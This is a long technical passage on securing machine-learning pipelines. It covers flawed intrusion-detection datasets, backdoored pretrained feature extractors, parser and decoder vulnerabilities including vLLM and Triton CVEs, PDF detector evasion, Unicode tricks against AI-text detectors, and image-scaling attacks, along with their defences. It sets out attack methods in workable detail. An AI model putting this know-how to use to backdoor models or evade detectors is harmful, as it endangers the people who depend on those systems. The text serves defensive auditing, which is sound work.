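Lanvin, Gimenez and colleagues (2022), in *Errors in the CICIDS2017 Dataset and the Significant Differences in Detection Performances It Makes*, also reported packets in the wrong order, duplicated packets and attacks without labels. In Thursday's recording alone, their version contains 64,185 port-scan flows that neither the original nor the first correction had labelled. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, extended the search for errors to the dataset's 2018 successor. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) describes how researchers have since repaired or rewritten CICFlowMeter and rerun it on the recorded packets. Detection rates from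 the original files are now mainly of historical interest.

It is less clear how much the errors distorted those rates. Pekar and Jozsa compared five versions of the dataset, two of which they produced with a different extraction program, and could not confirm the large improvements reported for earlier corrections. Their random forests scored highly on nearly all the data, flawed or not. They argue that badly measured flows still have enough statistical regularity for a classifier to learn from. As with the cancelling unit error, the training and test data contained the same faults. In operation, the classifier might receive its features from another program with different faults, or none. The scores of a naive Bayes classifier, which treats features as independent of each other, varied much more between versions, so a simple model may be a better indicator of bad data than a strong one.

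Pekar and Jozsa also question whether the repaired flows are the right ones. Commercial flow meters typically end a flow at the first FIN, as the original CICFlowMeter did, so the repair follows the TCP specification but departs from common practice. The patched program also kept updating flows after marking them as finished, which left some with more than 100 FIN or reset packets. For someone deploying a detector, using the same definition in training and in operation matters more than which definition is correct.

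Using the same program may not be enough to ensure this. According to *ConCap* (2025), developers made more than 30 further changes to CICFlowMeter in the two years after the corrected datasets appeared, and some of these changes altered features. In *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024), extracting the flows with a different program, HERA, increased the share of attacks detected by all four models tested, though not drastically. A trained classifier should therefore come with a record of the exact version and settings of the extraction code.

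### Tampered feature extractors

Some feature extractors are themselves trained models. A developer might download a neural network that turns images into feature vectors and train only a small classifier on top. This saves a lot of work, but everyone who uses the same extractor inherits its faults.

Zhang, Ji and Wang (2017) showed in *Modular Learning Component Attacks* that an attacker can plant such a fault. They altered an extractor so that its output for one chosen input moved towards the typical output for another class. In a skin cancer screening system, this caused the chosen patients to be misdiagnosed every time. The attack altered only a small fraction of the extractor's parameters, each by less than 0.001. It changed the classification of other patients by less than 2.5%, so an accuracy test on ordinary patients would have been unlikely to reveal it.

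The attacker needed some data similar to the developer's training data but no knowledge of the classifier. Different developers build different classifiers on the tampered extractor, but each classifier receives only the extractor's output. If the extractor gives a malicious input a vector typical of harmless ones, any classifier that handles harmless inputs correctly will probably accept it. Retraining the classifier alone doesn't help much, for the same reason as with collisions. Zhang and colleagues attribute the attack's success to the size and non-linearity of modern models, which let an attacker change the output for one input with little effect on the rest.

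They also estimated how far a tampered extractor might spread. Of 27,123 machine learning projects active on GitHub in 2016, 13.8% used at least one of seven popular pretrained components. Those components are now dated, and the figure measures how widely developers reused them, not how many had downloaded a malicious copy. In *BadEncoder* (2022), Jia, Liu and Gong used triggers that an attacker can add to any image, instead of targeting individual inputs. They showed that several classifiers built on one tampered image encoder inherited the same backdoor.

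As with the website's model file, a checksum here does not detect any change that the publisher made or that an official update contains.

### Ranking features by what an attacker gains

A feature's weight is a poor guide to its importance for security. What counts is how far an attacker can move the delivered value and how much this changes the score. In a linear model the largest shift an attacker can cause through feature i is

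|wᵢ| · Dᵢ / σᵢ

where Dᵢ is the greatest error the attacker can produce in the useful direction. For other classifiers, the auditor can try values across the attacker's range, including values on both sides of every tree threshold, and also NaN, infinity and a missing value.

Dividing the shift by the attacker's cost would give the damage per unit of control. But an extra line in a request and a staff password have no common price, so it makes more sense to group the routes by the access they require and then rank them by shift within each group. For the busy client, whose score is 5, the list could begin like this:

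| Route | What the attacker needs | Shift in score | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invent a sender address for each request | One line per request | −9.8 | −4.8 | admit |
| Leave out the length, which the software replaces with 0 | One omitted line per request | −3.5 | 1.5 | block |
| Split the requests between two addresses | A second address | −5 | 0 | admit |
| Change the unit of r to requests per second | Access to the settings | −9.8 | −4.8 | admit |

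The first and last routes produce the same shift, but anyone can attempt the first, whereas the last requires inside access and affects every client. The last therefore belongs high on a separate list of settings to protect. One client is too small a sample. Repeating the calculation for a few thousand recorded clients would show how many abusive clients each route admits and how many harmless ones it blocks.

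The hardest part is deciding what an attacker controls. Zaro counts 42 of 82 features as controllable, reasoning that attackers determine what their own machines send and when. He excludes the victim's replies and technical fields such as packet flags. These exclusions are reasonable for an attacker who uses standard software, but one who constructs packets by hand can set many of the technical fields.

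An attacker may be able to control even the features that describe the victim's replies. CICFlowMeter originally treated the sender of a flow's first packet as the side that opened the connection. Recording errors had put some replies first, so Engelen changed the program to correct the direction. In the GitHub discussion, mlanvin objected that an attacker can deliberately begin with a packet that looks like a reply, as some port scans do. The changed program could then swap the two sides and record the attacker's traffic as the victim's.

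Ranking features one by one also misses combinations. The busy client scores 1.5 if it leaves out its length and 3.4 if it instead sends 8 fewer requests, so the website blocks it either way. If it does both, it scores −0.1 and the website admits it. In a linear model the auditor can add up the shifts, but in a tree or neural network the auditor has to test the combinations.

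## Checking the code that reads files and text

Many routes in the inventory begin with a third-party parser or decoder. A malformed input may crash the program or overwrite memory. The parser or decoder can also run normally but return different content from what a person or another program finds in the same bytes. Testers have good tools for finding crashes, but crash tests don't detect this second kind of failure.

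### Turning a wrong prediction into a crash

Fuzzing, a common way to look for crashes, feeds a program many random or slightly damaged inputs and records the ones that make it fail. Stevens and colleagues used American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a fuzzer that mutates inputs with a genetic algorithm to reach as much of the program's code as possible. AFL detects only crashes, so it reports nothing if a face detector overlooks a face and exits normally.

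To find errors of this kind, Stevens and colleagues devised steered fuzzing, in which the tester makes the program crash whenever its answer is wrong. They applied it to OpenCV, a popular open-source library for image processing, in four steps:

1. They chose a portrait in which OpenCV found a face, so they knew the right answer.
2. They wrapped the image-reading code in a handler that ended the program normally after a memory fault. This hid the ordinary crashes, of which there were "disturbingly" many.
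3. After the face detection step they inserted a test that wrote to an invalid memory address, and so crashed the program, if the number of faces was zero.
4. AFL mutated the portrait and reported each version that caused a crash. In every one of them, OpenCV had read the file and found no face.

After 10.1 million mutations, the fuzzer AFL produced a JPEG file that exposed a decoding fault in OpenCV. OpenCV decoded the file incorrectly and found no face in it, while Google Photos displayed it as a clear portrait. All five trials produced such a file. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the trained model, because the fault occurs before the image reaches it.

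A steered fuzzer cannot determine whether a mutated input should still get the original answer, so a person had to look at the picture and confirm that the face was still there. The same limitation affects other pipelines. Suppose a tester fuzzes the web classifier with the busy client's recorded traffic and inserts a crash wherever p is 0.5 or less. The fuzzer will soon delete half the requests and report an evasion, although the client has only become less busy. A better test would crash the program when its values for r and b differ from those of an independent counter.

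### Seven bugs from 2016

Stevens and colleagues found seven bugs in four programs. Malheur, one of the four, groups malicious programs that behave similarly, based on reports of their behaviour. It opens compressed reports with libarchive, a library that came with Linux and OS X.

| Software | Fault | Effect | CVE number |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV | Memory corruption when freeing an image matrix | Code execution | CVE-2016-1516 |
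| OpenCV | Memory corruption when freeing an image matrix | Denial of service | CVE-2016-1517 |
| OpenCV | Partial decoding of some JPEG files | Missed face | None |
| libarchive | Inconsistent handling of compressed archives | Code execution | CVE-2016-1541 |
| Malheur | Unsafe bounds check during feature extraction | Overwritten features, wrong clusters | None |
| Malheur | Lost precision when converting numbers | No effect found | None |
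| scikit-learn | Lost precision when converting numbers | Wrong predictions | None |

The bounds bug in Malheur gave an attacker the most unusual power, which was to use one file to change the features of files that other people had submitted. Malheur used an array index that depended on the input, so a damaged archive could make it write past the intended memory and over the feature matrix, which holds the feature vectors of all samples. On the website, the equivalent would be one client's request changing another client's r. However, Stevens and colleagues demonstrated the attack with address space layout randomisation (ASLR) switched off. ASLR protects a program by placing its data at unpredictable addresses, and an attacker would have needed a second bug to get around it.

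The scikit-learn bug began in NumPy, the library that supplies its arrays. If a developer did not specify a number type, NumPy could store mixed types under the general label "object". scikit-learn checked only that the training and test data had the same type, so two "object" arrays passed. When the numbers were very large, a later conversion dropped digits, which drastically changed the coefficients of a linear regression. Stevens and colleagues found this by reading the source code, because AFL did not work with Python.

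The maintainers of libarchive and Malheur fixed the bugs in their code in 2016, and since then damaged archives have no longer got past the import step. Stevens and colleagues chose which programs to examine, so their results show what kinds of bugs occur in such code but not how common they are.

They also tested a simple filter that tries to load each image with PIL, a Python image library, and rejects any that fail. Of 3,197 images that crashed OpenCV, 7 (0.22%) got through. Flickr's own image software let 6 through. The paper prints the PIL figure as 0.0022%, apparently by adding a percent sign to the fraction. The PIL result is also hard to reconcile with the paper's earlier remark that most of the crashing images could be rendered.

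The filter does not prevent the missed face, because that photo is a correctly formatted JPEG. AFL also did not have to get past PIL when it generated the 3,197 images. An attacker who knows about the filter can search for images that load in PIL but crash OpenCV, and needs only one, so the 0.22% figure is weak evidence of how the filter would perform against an adaptive attack.

### Why the prediction bugs got no CVE number

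A CVE number identifies an entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, which administrators and scanning tools use to decide what to update. The three bugs that received CVE numbers allowed code execution or denial of service. Those that only changed predictions or clusters received none, even though one gave an attacker control of the feature matrix. Maintainers labelled many of these bugs "WONTFIX". Stevens and colleagues concluded that people misunderstood the threat. They also noted that responsibility was hard to assign, since it was unclear whether Malheur's maintainers should worry about bugs in libarchive, or whether OpenCV should run more slowly to handle bad input that application developers had failed to filter.

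For an auditor, the consequence is that a scanner that looks up CVE numbers would have found three of the seven bugs.

At least one silent fault has since received a CVE number. It affects vLLM, an open-source program that runs large language models and answers requests over a network. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-34760 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, the audio library vLLM used averaged a recording's channels equally, whereas an international standard prescribes a weighted mix. The model could therefore receive different sound from what a listener heard. In principle, an attacker could put words into a channel that the standard mix makes nearly inaudible. OSV's *CVE-2026-34760* (2026) rates the severity as medium, 5.9 out of 10, and version 0.18.0 of vLLM fixes the fault.

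### Decoders and request parsers in inference servers

Memory errors also still occur in decoders. vLLM had a much more serious flaw from version 0.8.3 until version 0.14.1 fixed it. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* describes a chain of two faults. If someone sent an invalid image, PIL raised an error, and vLLM returned the error message to the sender. The message contained a memory address, which reduced the number of guesses needed to defeat ASLR from 4 billion to about 8. The attacker could then exploit a buffer overflow in a JPEG2000 image decoder to run code on the server.

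In 2017 Stevens and colleagues had to switch ASLR off for their demonstration, and suggested that an attacker could combine the attack with a separate information leak. The vLLM chain does this, using a leak from PIL, the library Stevens and colleagues had proposed as a filter. Rejecting a bad file is only safe if the rejection message reveals nothing, so the server should write the details to its own log and send the client a fixed message.

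Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw critical, 9.8 out of 10, and offers no workaround that meets the company's criteria. An attacker only has to supply the address of a malicious video, which the server fetches and decodes. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) describes the target as a server running a video model and adds that vLLM requires no authentication by default.

The overflow was in a decoder that vLLM reached through OpenCV and FFmpeg, a library for video and sound. An inventory that lists only "vLLM" as the code that reads the input would miss it. The auditor has to follow the dependencies down to the individual decoders and should ask which formats the service needs. If its users send only JPEG and PNG images, a JPEG2000 decoder adds attack surface without any benefit.

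Code that parses requests can fail before a decoder even runs. Triton Inference Server, NVIDIA's program for serving models, had several such faults in 2026:

- A malformed request header could crash versions before r26.02, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-24175* (2026).
- Data that the server had not validated could cause an error that no code handled. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server EVBufferToJson Uncaught Exception Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2026) notes that an attacker needed no login for this.
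- A large compressed payload could cause a denial of service, as NVD's *CVE-2026-24158 Detail* records.

The last fault is relevant to the website, whose only check on b is an upper limit on request size. A small compressed request can unpack into a very large one, so the limit must also apply to the unpacked data.

heise online's *AI Tools* reports a group of five flaws in Triton along with flaws in DALI, an NVIDIA library that prepares images and videos for models. The Triton flaws mostly allowed crashes, while those in DALI could let malicious code onto the system. heise knew of no attacks at the time. By September the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (2026) was warning of further vulnerabilities in Triton versions up to 26.06, so an operator who had updated to r26.02 and stopped there was exposed again. Advisories establish that a fault existed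 and which version repairs it, but they rarely reveal how often anyone exploited it.

### PDF detectors that miss what Adobe Reader runs

Two parsers can disagree without either program reporting an error. Suppose the website's classifier has its own request parser, which reads two requests sent together as one long request, while the application behind it handles both. A client that sends 40 requests of 200 bytes, in pairs, should get a score of 0.5 and be blocked. The classifier's parser instead counts 20 requests of 400 bytes, so the score is −2.5 and the website lets the client in.

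In *Extract Me If You Can*, Carmony, Zhang and colleagues (2016) measured this problem in detectors of malicious PDF files. Most malicious PDFs in their collection contained JavaScript code, which Adobe Reader executes when it opens the file. A detector has to find this code before it can judge it. To obtain a reference, they compared traces of Reader's execution on files with JavaScript, files without it and malformed files. They used the comparison to find where the code passes through Reader, and modified Reader to output the code there.

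They then ran four open-source tools on 163,306 PDFs. Compared with Reader 11.0.08, the tools on average missed the JavaScript in 10.1% of the files that contained it, and in 22.5% of the malicious ones. jsunpack-n failed to find any JavaScript in 11 malicious files, compared with more than 420 for each of the other three tools.

Carmony and colleagues traced the failures to four causes:

- Programming errors, such as stopping early at a comment in an unexpected place.
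- Misreadings of the specification or deliberate shortcuts. Two tools, for example, tried to decrypt documents that an update had already changed to plain text.
- Missing support for parts or extensions of the format.
- Ambiguities, where the specification leaves a case open or Reader tolerates a mistake. Reader accepts a misspelled keyword, for instance, and so do the tools, but one of them failed when a file combined the misspelling with a missing table of contents.

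An attacker can combine these weaknesses. Carmony and colleagues started with a working malicious file that 30 of 55 commercial virus scanners flagged. After they wrapped its content in layers of encoding that many parsers handled badly, none of 57 scanners flagged it, and the attack still worked in Reader.

Changing the parser's output was less effective against PDFrate, a classifier that uses structural features such as the number and size of a PDF's objects. Its three models rated the original file 86 to 91% likely to be malicious, and the change lowered this only to between 66 and 82%. When Carmony and colleagues also moved the attack into a harmless tax form, the ratings fell to between 2 and 11%. Two of the three models rated the resulting file less likely to be malicious than the unmodified form.

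A detector can also disagree with the real reader by counting content that the reader ignores. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, describes how attackers inserted objects that Reader never parses because the file's table of contents doesn't list them. An early version of PDFrate did parse them, so attackers could make a malicious file look harmless without changing what Reader did with it. According to the survey, developers can stop this by making the detector parse files the way Reader does.

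PJScan, another detector in the study, classified PDFs by their JavaScript and caught 68% of the malicious ones. Its own parser extracted code from only 1,021 of the 1,453 malicious files (70%), so the classifier caught nearly all the malicious files whose code it received. When Reader 9.5.0 extracted the code instead, detection rose to 96% and false alarms rose from 0.18% to 0.32%. The comparison slightly favours the new version because Carmony and colleagues left out files that Reader could not open, which also made the training data more uniform.

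### Text that looks the same and reads differently

Unicode, the standard that covers most writing systems, gives each character a number called a code point. The Latin letter a is U+0061 and the Cyrillic а is U+0430, although many fonts draw them identically. Such look-alikes are called homoglyphs. Zero-width characters take up no space on the screen, so a word looks the same with or without them, but a program that compares code points treats the two versions as different words.

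*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found that invisible characters and homoglyphs in text messages arrived intact over both SMS and its successor, RCS, and looked the same on Android and iOS.

Inserting invisible characters into text can make a classifier flag far more documents or far fewer. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested nine detectors of AI-generated text. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged about 1% of human documents, then inserted zero-width characters into both human and AI-generated text. One detector, which measures how probable each word is, then wrongly flagged 98% of the human documents. Another, a trained neural network, flagged no documents of either kind. Earlier studies had mostly altered only the AI-generated text, which would have made the first detector appear to improve. Tests should therefore alter harmless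 inputs as well, since formatting software can insert these characters without the writer's knowledge.

### What Unicode normalisation repairs and destroys

Unicode normalisation converts different encodings of a character into a single one. It is unrelated to rescaling features, which is also called normalisation. The standard defines four forms. NFC combines a letter and a separate accent into one code point where possible, and NFD splits them. NFKC and NFKD do the same and also replace stylistic variants with the plain character.

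| Raw text | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| A followed by a separate ring | Å | Å |
| Gothic-style T (U+1D517) | Unchanged | T |
| 2⁵ | 2⁵ | 25 |
| Word with a zero-width space inside | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Cyrillic а in an English word | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The last two rows are the attacks, and no standard form repairs them. *Stringalign* (2026), a paper on evaluating transcription software, explains that homoglyphs cannot be normalised to a common code point because Unicode treats them as different characters. The Unicode Consortium publishes separate lists of these "confusables".

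The third row shows how NFKC can destroy meaning by turning 2⁵ into 25. *Data interference* (2025), a study of text collections for linguistic research, acknowledges that people call NFKC "destructive" for this reason but still uses it because it makes equivalent strings match. It suggests keeping the lost information as metadata. Similarly, a classifier can use a feature that counts the characters the cleaning step changed, much as an extra feature can record whether a length was missing.

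Shill and Nandi tested cleaning by removing zero-width characters, replacing homoglyphs using a table of 47 pairs and applying NFKC. This exactly restored 97% of the documents with zero-width characters, and the share of human documents that the probability-based detector wrongly flagged fell from 98% back to 1%. On one of their two collections, detection of documents with homoglyphs recovered to 86–104% of its original level. Some detectors recovered very little on the second collection, where the homoglyph attack also swapped words.

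Unicode's full list of confusables, a larger table with 1,861 entries that map to basic Latin characters, did worse overall. It removed 98% of the planted homoglyphs, compared with 62% for the small table, but it also rewrote 15% of the clean documents, compared with 3%, and made four of the nine detectors misclassify more human writing as machine-generated. One reason is that the list maps several characters to the same letter, so a look-alike of capital I becomes a lowercase l.

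The small table performed well partly because Shill and Nandi built it around the substitutions in their test data. Even so, it missed one Cyrillic version of capital I, and an attacker can choose other homoglyphs that it lacks. Both collections also contain only English. On a Russian website, replacing Cyrillic letters with Latin ones would damage nearly every word.

*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), another paper on detecting AI-generated text, goes further and also strips accents and every invisible format character. This does little harm in English, but in French it turns both *péché* (sin) and *pêche* (peach) into *peche*. Stripping format characters also damages Persian text, which uses one of them inside ordinary words, and many emoji, which need another to join their parts.

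The paper also reports a result that seems to contradict the rule of preparing data the same way for training and use. Its detector worked best when the developers trained it on raw text and cleaned only the incoming text. The training data contained altered examples, and cleaning them removed what the model could have learned from them. This does not make mismatches safe in general, because here the training data also included ordinary text, which is similar to cleaned text.

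Normalisation also has to come before any check for forbidden characters. NFKC converts the full-width "less than" sign (＜) into the ordinary one (<), which can open a script tag in a web page. If the filter runs first, it lets the full-width sign through, and NFKC then converts it into the character the filter was meant to block.

Cleaning the text doesn't help when an attacker replaces whole words, because the new words are ordinary text. Shill and Nandi swapped about a fifth of the words in each document for synonyms, which lowered one leading detector's success rate from 74% to 30%.

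### Comparing the defences

Five common defences address different parts of the problem:

| Defence | If the reader breaks | If two readers disagree | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxing | Limits the damage | No effect | Time to start or reset the sandbox |
| Memory-safe decoder | Prevents most memory corruption, but not every crash | No effect | Replacing and retesting old code |
| Strict rejection | Keeps malformed inputs from later readers | Removes many ambiguous inputs | Loss of some legitimate inputs |
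| Re-encoding | Protects later readers, but not the re-encoder | Helps if everyone receives the new version | Loss of detail |
| One reader for all components | No effect | Removes disagreement between programs | Speed, and dependence on one program |

A sandbox is a restricted environment that isolates a program from the rest of the system. If the operator runs the extractor in a new sandbox for each input, a malicious file cannot overwrite the features extracted from other people's inputs, as it could in Malheur. But an attacker who takes over the extractor can still choose the output for their own input, without needing a real object that produces it. The code outside the sandbox should therefore treat this output as untrusted and check that each value is possible.

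Languages such as Rust and Java prevent a program from writing outside the memory allocated for its data. A decoder written in one of them would probably have avoided the four memory bugs that Stevens and colleagues found and the overflow behind the vLLM flaw. It could still have decoded a portrait incorrectly, averaged sound channels in the wrong way or stopped at an unexpected header. Python is memory-safe too, but its image and number libraries pass much of their work to code in C or C++, which lack this protection.

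Strict rejection, which refuses any input that departs from the specification, works best for formats whose specification is short and clear. Carmony and colleagues argue that blocking PDFs that Reader cannot open does users no harm, but their figures suggest that this depends on the version. Among files with JavaScript, Reader 11.0.08 rejected about 30% of the malicious ones and 4% of the harmless ones, partly because it no longer opened files with many older exploits. Reader 9.5.0 rejected under 1% of the malicious files and 8% of the harmless ones. If a company's staff used the newer version, a filter based on the older one would block harmless documents that they could open and stop almost no attacks. Strict rejection also does not stop a malicious file that follows the specification exactly.

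Re-encoding means decoding an input once and writing the content out again in a simple standard form, such as uncompressed pixels or cleaned text, so that later programs read a file produced by the operator's own software. The re-encoder still has to read the hostile original, so it belongs in a sandbox. Re-encoding resolves a disagreement between the checking program and the recipient's program only if the recipient also gets the new version. If a mail filter checks a re-encoded document but delivers the original, Reader may still run code that was missing from the version the filter checked. Re-encoding can also alter pixel values and erase clues that a malware detector relies on, so developers have to test the classifier on re-encoded inputs before deploying it.

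Using one reader for everything addresses the cause of the disagreement, and PJScan's improvement shows how much this can help. But it was slow. Carmony and colleagues needed 3.93 seconds per file with Reader, compared with 0.05 seconds for PJScan's own parser, partly because they reset a virtual machine after each file in case the file had infected Reader. At those speeds, their whole collection would take more than seven days on one machine instead of about two and a quarter hours. They estimated that keeping the virtual machine in memory would save about 2 seconds per file. Reader also revealed only code that ran automatically, so the method missed nine malicious files whose code ran only after a click.

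The version of the reader also affects which files yield code. Reader 9.5.0 and 11.0.08 both produced JavaScript from 4,376 files, but 328 files yielded code only in the newer version and 21 only in the older one. The shared reader therefore has to be the version that users run, and Carmony and colleagues recommend the approach mainly for companies that control which version that is.

The problem is easier for the website, which can take r and b from the application that handles the requests, so that the classifier counts what the application processed. If the classifier has to keep its own parser, the operator can compare the two counts for each client and investigate any difference. This would immediately reveal the client whose 40 requests arrived as 20.

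## Checking what image resizing and audio resampling discard

Resizing can change what an image shows, even if the decoder opened it correctly. Most image classifiers accept only one size, such as 224 × 224 pixels, so the pipeline shrinks larger images first. Many resizers compute the small image from only a fraction of the original pixels. In an image-scaling attack, someone who knows which pixels these are alters them so that the classifier receives one picture while people who open the file see another.

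Xiao, Chen and colleagues introduced the attack in *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019). All nine popular models they examined had a fixed input size, so images of any other size had to be resized. Systems with their own cameras often resize too. NVIDIA's sample models for self-driving cars took images of 200 × 66 pixels, while the cameras NVIDIA recommended for them delivered up to 1928 × 1208, about 176 times as many pixels.

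### Which pixels a resizer uses

Nearest-neighbour scaling copies single pixels and ignores the rest. At a ratio of 4:1 in each direction it uses one pixel from every block of 4 × 4, or 1 in 16. Take a row of eight pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 255 (white):

0, 200, 200, 200, 0, 200, 200, 200

A resizer that keeps the first of every four pixels returns two black pixels (0, 0). One that averages each group of four returns two light grey pixels (150, 150), roughly what a person sees from a distance.

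Most other methods compute a weighted average over a small window called a kernel. Quiring, Klein and colleagues, in *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020), derived an upper limit for the share of pixels that a resizer uses:

r ≤ (σ_h · σ_v) / (β_h · β_v)

Here σ is the kernel width in pixels, β is the scaling ratio, and h and v stand for horizontal and vertical. Bilinear scaling with a fixed two-pixel kernel uses at most 4 of every 16 pixels at a 4:1 ratio. Bicubic scaling with a four-pixel kernel can use all 16 at that ratio, but only 16 of every 64 at 8:1. Attackers can therefore lower the share of pixels used by submitting a larger image.

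The kernel width depends on the library as well as the method. Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three libraries and found these widths:

| Method | OpenCV 4.1 | TensorFlow 1.14 | Pillow 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2β |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4β |
| Lanczos | 8 | not available | 6β |
| Area | β | β | β |

If the formula for the kernel's width includes the scaling ratio β, the kernel grows with β and covers every pixel. The setting "bilinear" therefore selects a vulnerable resizer in one library and a fairly robust one in another. These library versions are old, so an auditor should test the installed version. One simple test is to change the pixels of a small image one at a time, each by a large amount, and count how many changes affect the output.

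When an image is shrunk 3:1, OpenCV's bilinear sampling point falls exactly on a pixel and the neighbouring pixels get zero weight, so the method behaves like nearest neighbour. An attacker who can choose the image's dimensions can force this ratio.

In signal processing, this effect is called aliasing. Samples taken too far apart can make a fine pattern look like a coarse one, and Quiring and colleagues describe image-scaling attacks as targeted aliasing. The website from the running example would have the same problem if, to save effort, it examined only the first second of every four and multiplied the request count by 4. The busy client could send 49 of its 50 requests in the unexamined seconds. The website would then calculate r = 4, b = 700 and a score of −4.2, and admit the client. Choosing which seconds to examine at random would make this much harder.

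### The attack as an optimisation problem

The attacker starts with a source image S, which people should see, and a smaller target image T, which the model should receive. Xiao and colleagues look for the smallest change Δ that satisfies both aims:

minimise ‖Δ‖²

subject to |scale(S + Δ) − T| ≤ ε for every output pixel, and 0 ≤ S + Δ ≤ 255

‖Δ‖² is the sum of the squared pixel changes, and ε is the permitted deviation from the target. Common resizers are linear, so scale(A) can be written as L·A·R, where the matrices L and R contain the kernel's weights. This makes the task a quadratic program, which existing software can solve. Since resizers treat the horizontal and vertical directions separately, an attacker can also solve it one row or column at a time.

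The cost of the attack follows from the weights. Suppose one output pixel is a weighted sum of input pixels with weights wᵢ, and the attacker wants to shift it by t. If kernels don't overlap and no pixel hits its limits, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the smallest possible sum of squared changes:

‖Δ‖² = t² / Σwᵢ²

Averaging over many pixels makes Σwᵢ² small, so the attacker must change the image more. The following table shows this for a shift of 100 at a ratio of 4:1. It measures visibility by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), 10·log₁₀(255² / mean squared change), which is higher when two images are more alike.

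| Method | Pixels used out of 16 | Σwᵢ² | Sum of squared changes | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 20.2 dB |
| Bilinear, fixed kernel with equal weights | 4 | 1/4 | 40,000 | 14.2 dB |
| Area | 16 | 1/16 | 160,000 | 8.1 dB |

Quiring and colleagues regard more than 25 dB as a strong match and less than 15 dB as a failed attack. At 8:1, the nearest-neighbour attack reaches 26.2 dB.

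Xiao and colleagues built images that looked like a sheep at full size and a wolf after downscaling. These worked against the default resizers of the neural network frameworks Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch. The researchers did not confirm the attack for area or Lanczos scaling, but warned against treating a scaling method as safe just because their program had failed to produce an attack image for it.

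They also attacked commercial image recognition services whose resizing settings they did not know. To find the settings, they considered 600 combinations of 100 input sizes, two libraries and three methods. Each test image could check four combinations at once because each quarter contained a different animal that appeared only under one combination, so 150 queries covered them all in a few minutes. They then sent 935 images altered to show a sheep only after resizing. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent classified every one as a sheep or goat, while the results for Microsoft Azure were less uniform.

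The attack also undermines human review. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) points out that a reviewer can approve a harmless picture while the machine receives a malicious one, or a machine can approve an image in which people see forbidden content. The same technique can hide poisoned training data. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) examines changes that appear only after the training software shrinks the images, so someone who checks the original files will miss them. People who label or review training images should therefore see the resized versions.

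### Resizers and filters that resist the attack

Quiring and colleagues tested the attack with 600 source images and VGG19, a widely used image classifier. They also asked 36 people which objects they could see in the altered images. The participants missed most attacks on OpenCV and TensorFlow once the scaling ratio exceeded 5. Attacks on Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling usually produced the intended class, but the participants always noticed the hidden picture. Pillow's nearest-neighbour scaling was as vulnerable as OpenCV and TensorFlow.

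They then attacked the robust methods with full knowledge of them. For Pillow, they tried to hide the changes by allowing large changes to only two pixels at a time and changing the rest by at most 10 brightness levels. This worked for none of 120 images with bilinear scaling and for one with bicubic scaling, and that one showed obvious traces. The attack on area scaling always produced the attacker's class, but it largely destroyed the source image, with an average PSNR of 8.6 dB or less. Choosing source images that already resembled the target raised the average to 16 dB at best, and the target was still visible.

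With area scaling, the altered pixels still contribute to the average, and the remaining noise sometimes made VGG19 misclassify the image. The attacker can no longer choose the predicted class, but may still be able to cause a wrong prediction.

Quiring and colleagues proposed repairing the image before resizing it, to also restore the correct answer. Their filter replaces each pixel that the resizer will use with the median of the surrounding pixels that it will ignore. At 4:1 with nearest-neighbour scaling, the window has 64 pixels, 60 of which count towards the median. An attacker therefore has to alter about 30 pixels instead of one.

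With this median filter, VGG19 gave the source image's original answer for at least 99.6% of the attack images. It gave the same answer with and without the filter for at least 98.9% of unaltered images. A faster version that picks a random neighbour instead of the median restored 88 to 98% of the answers. Both filters took much less time to run than VGG19. An attacker who knew about the median filter had to change about 40% of the pixels in each window before the attack began to succeed, and changing 20% already left clear traces.

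All these tests assume the attacker wants the small image to show a particular picture. If any wrong answer will do, much smaller changes may be enough, because neural networks often misclassify adversarial examples, which are images altered in ways people cannot see. If a shift of 3 brightness levels in the resized image causes an error, the attack on area scaling has a PSNR of 38.6 dB instead of 8.1 dB. The median filter has the same limit, since raising just over half the pixels in a smooth area by 3 levels raises the area's median by 3.

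In 2022 Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz presented an attack that combines image scaling with adversarial examples. It must be fitted to a particular model in repeated steps, whereas the original scaling attack works whatever model comes after the resizer. For this reason Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) left it out of their tests in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, so their results don't cover it. A robust resizer blocks the easier, original attack, but it can't protect a model that is itself vulnerable to adversarial examples.

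### Detecting altered images

A robust resizer does not alert the operator to an attempted attack. Detection can reveal the attempt and help to clean an image collection. Quiring, Müller and Rieck compared two approaches to detection.

The first looks for the regular grid that the altered pixels form. This grid produces sharp peaks when software breaks the image down into waves of different frequencies. The defender knows both image sizes and can calculate where the peaks must lie. For an image 896 pixels wide that shrinks to 224, they are 224 and 448 steps from the centre of the spectrum. The positions matter because ordinary images also have peaks, for example when they show a car's radiator grille. An older method that counted peaks anywhere in the spectrum did no better than guessing.

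The second approach compares the original image's pixels with those of a copy that the defender has either shrunk and enlarged again or passed through the median filter.

Each test set contained equal numbers of altered and unaltered images, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. When the attack replaced the whole picture, the best frequency method reached 100% accuracy and the best pixel comparison 99.8%. Small changes were harder to find. When the change was a black square covering 225 of the small image's 50,176 pixels, the best frequency method reached 89.8% and the best pixel comparison 76.4%. Most other methods scored close to 50%.

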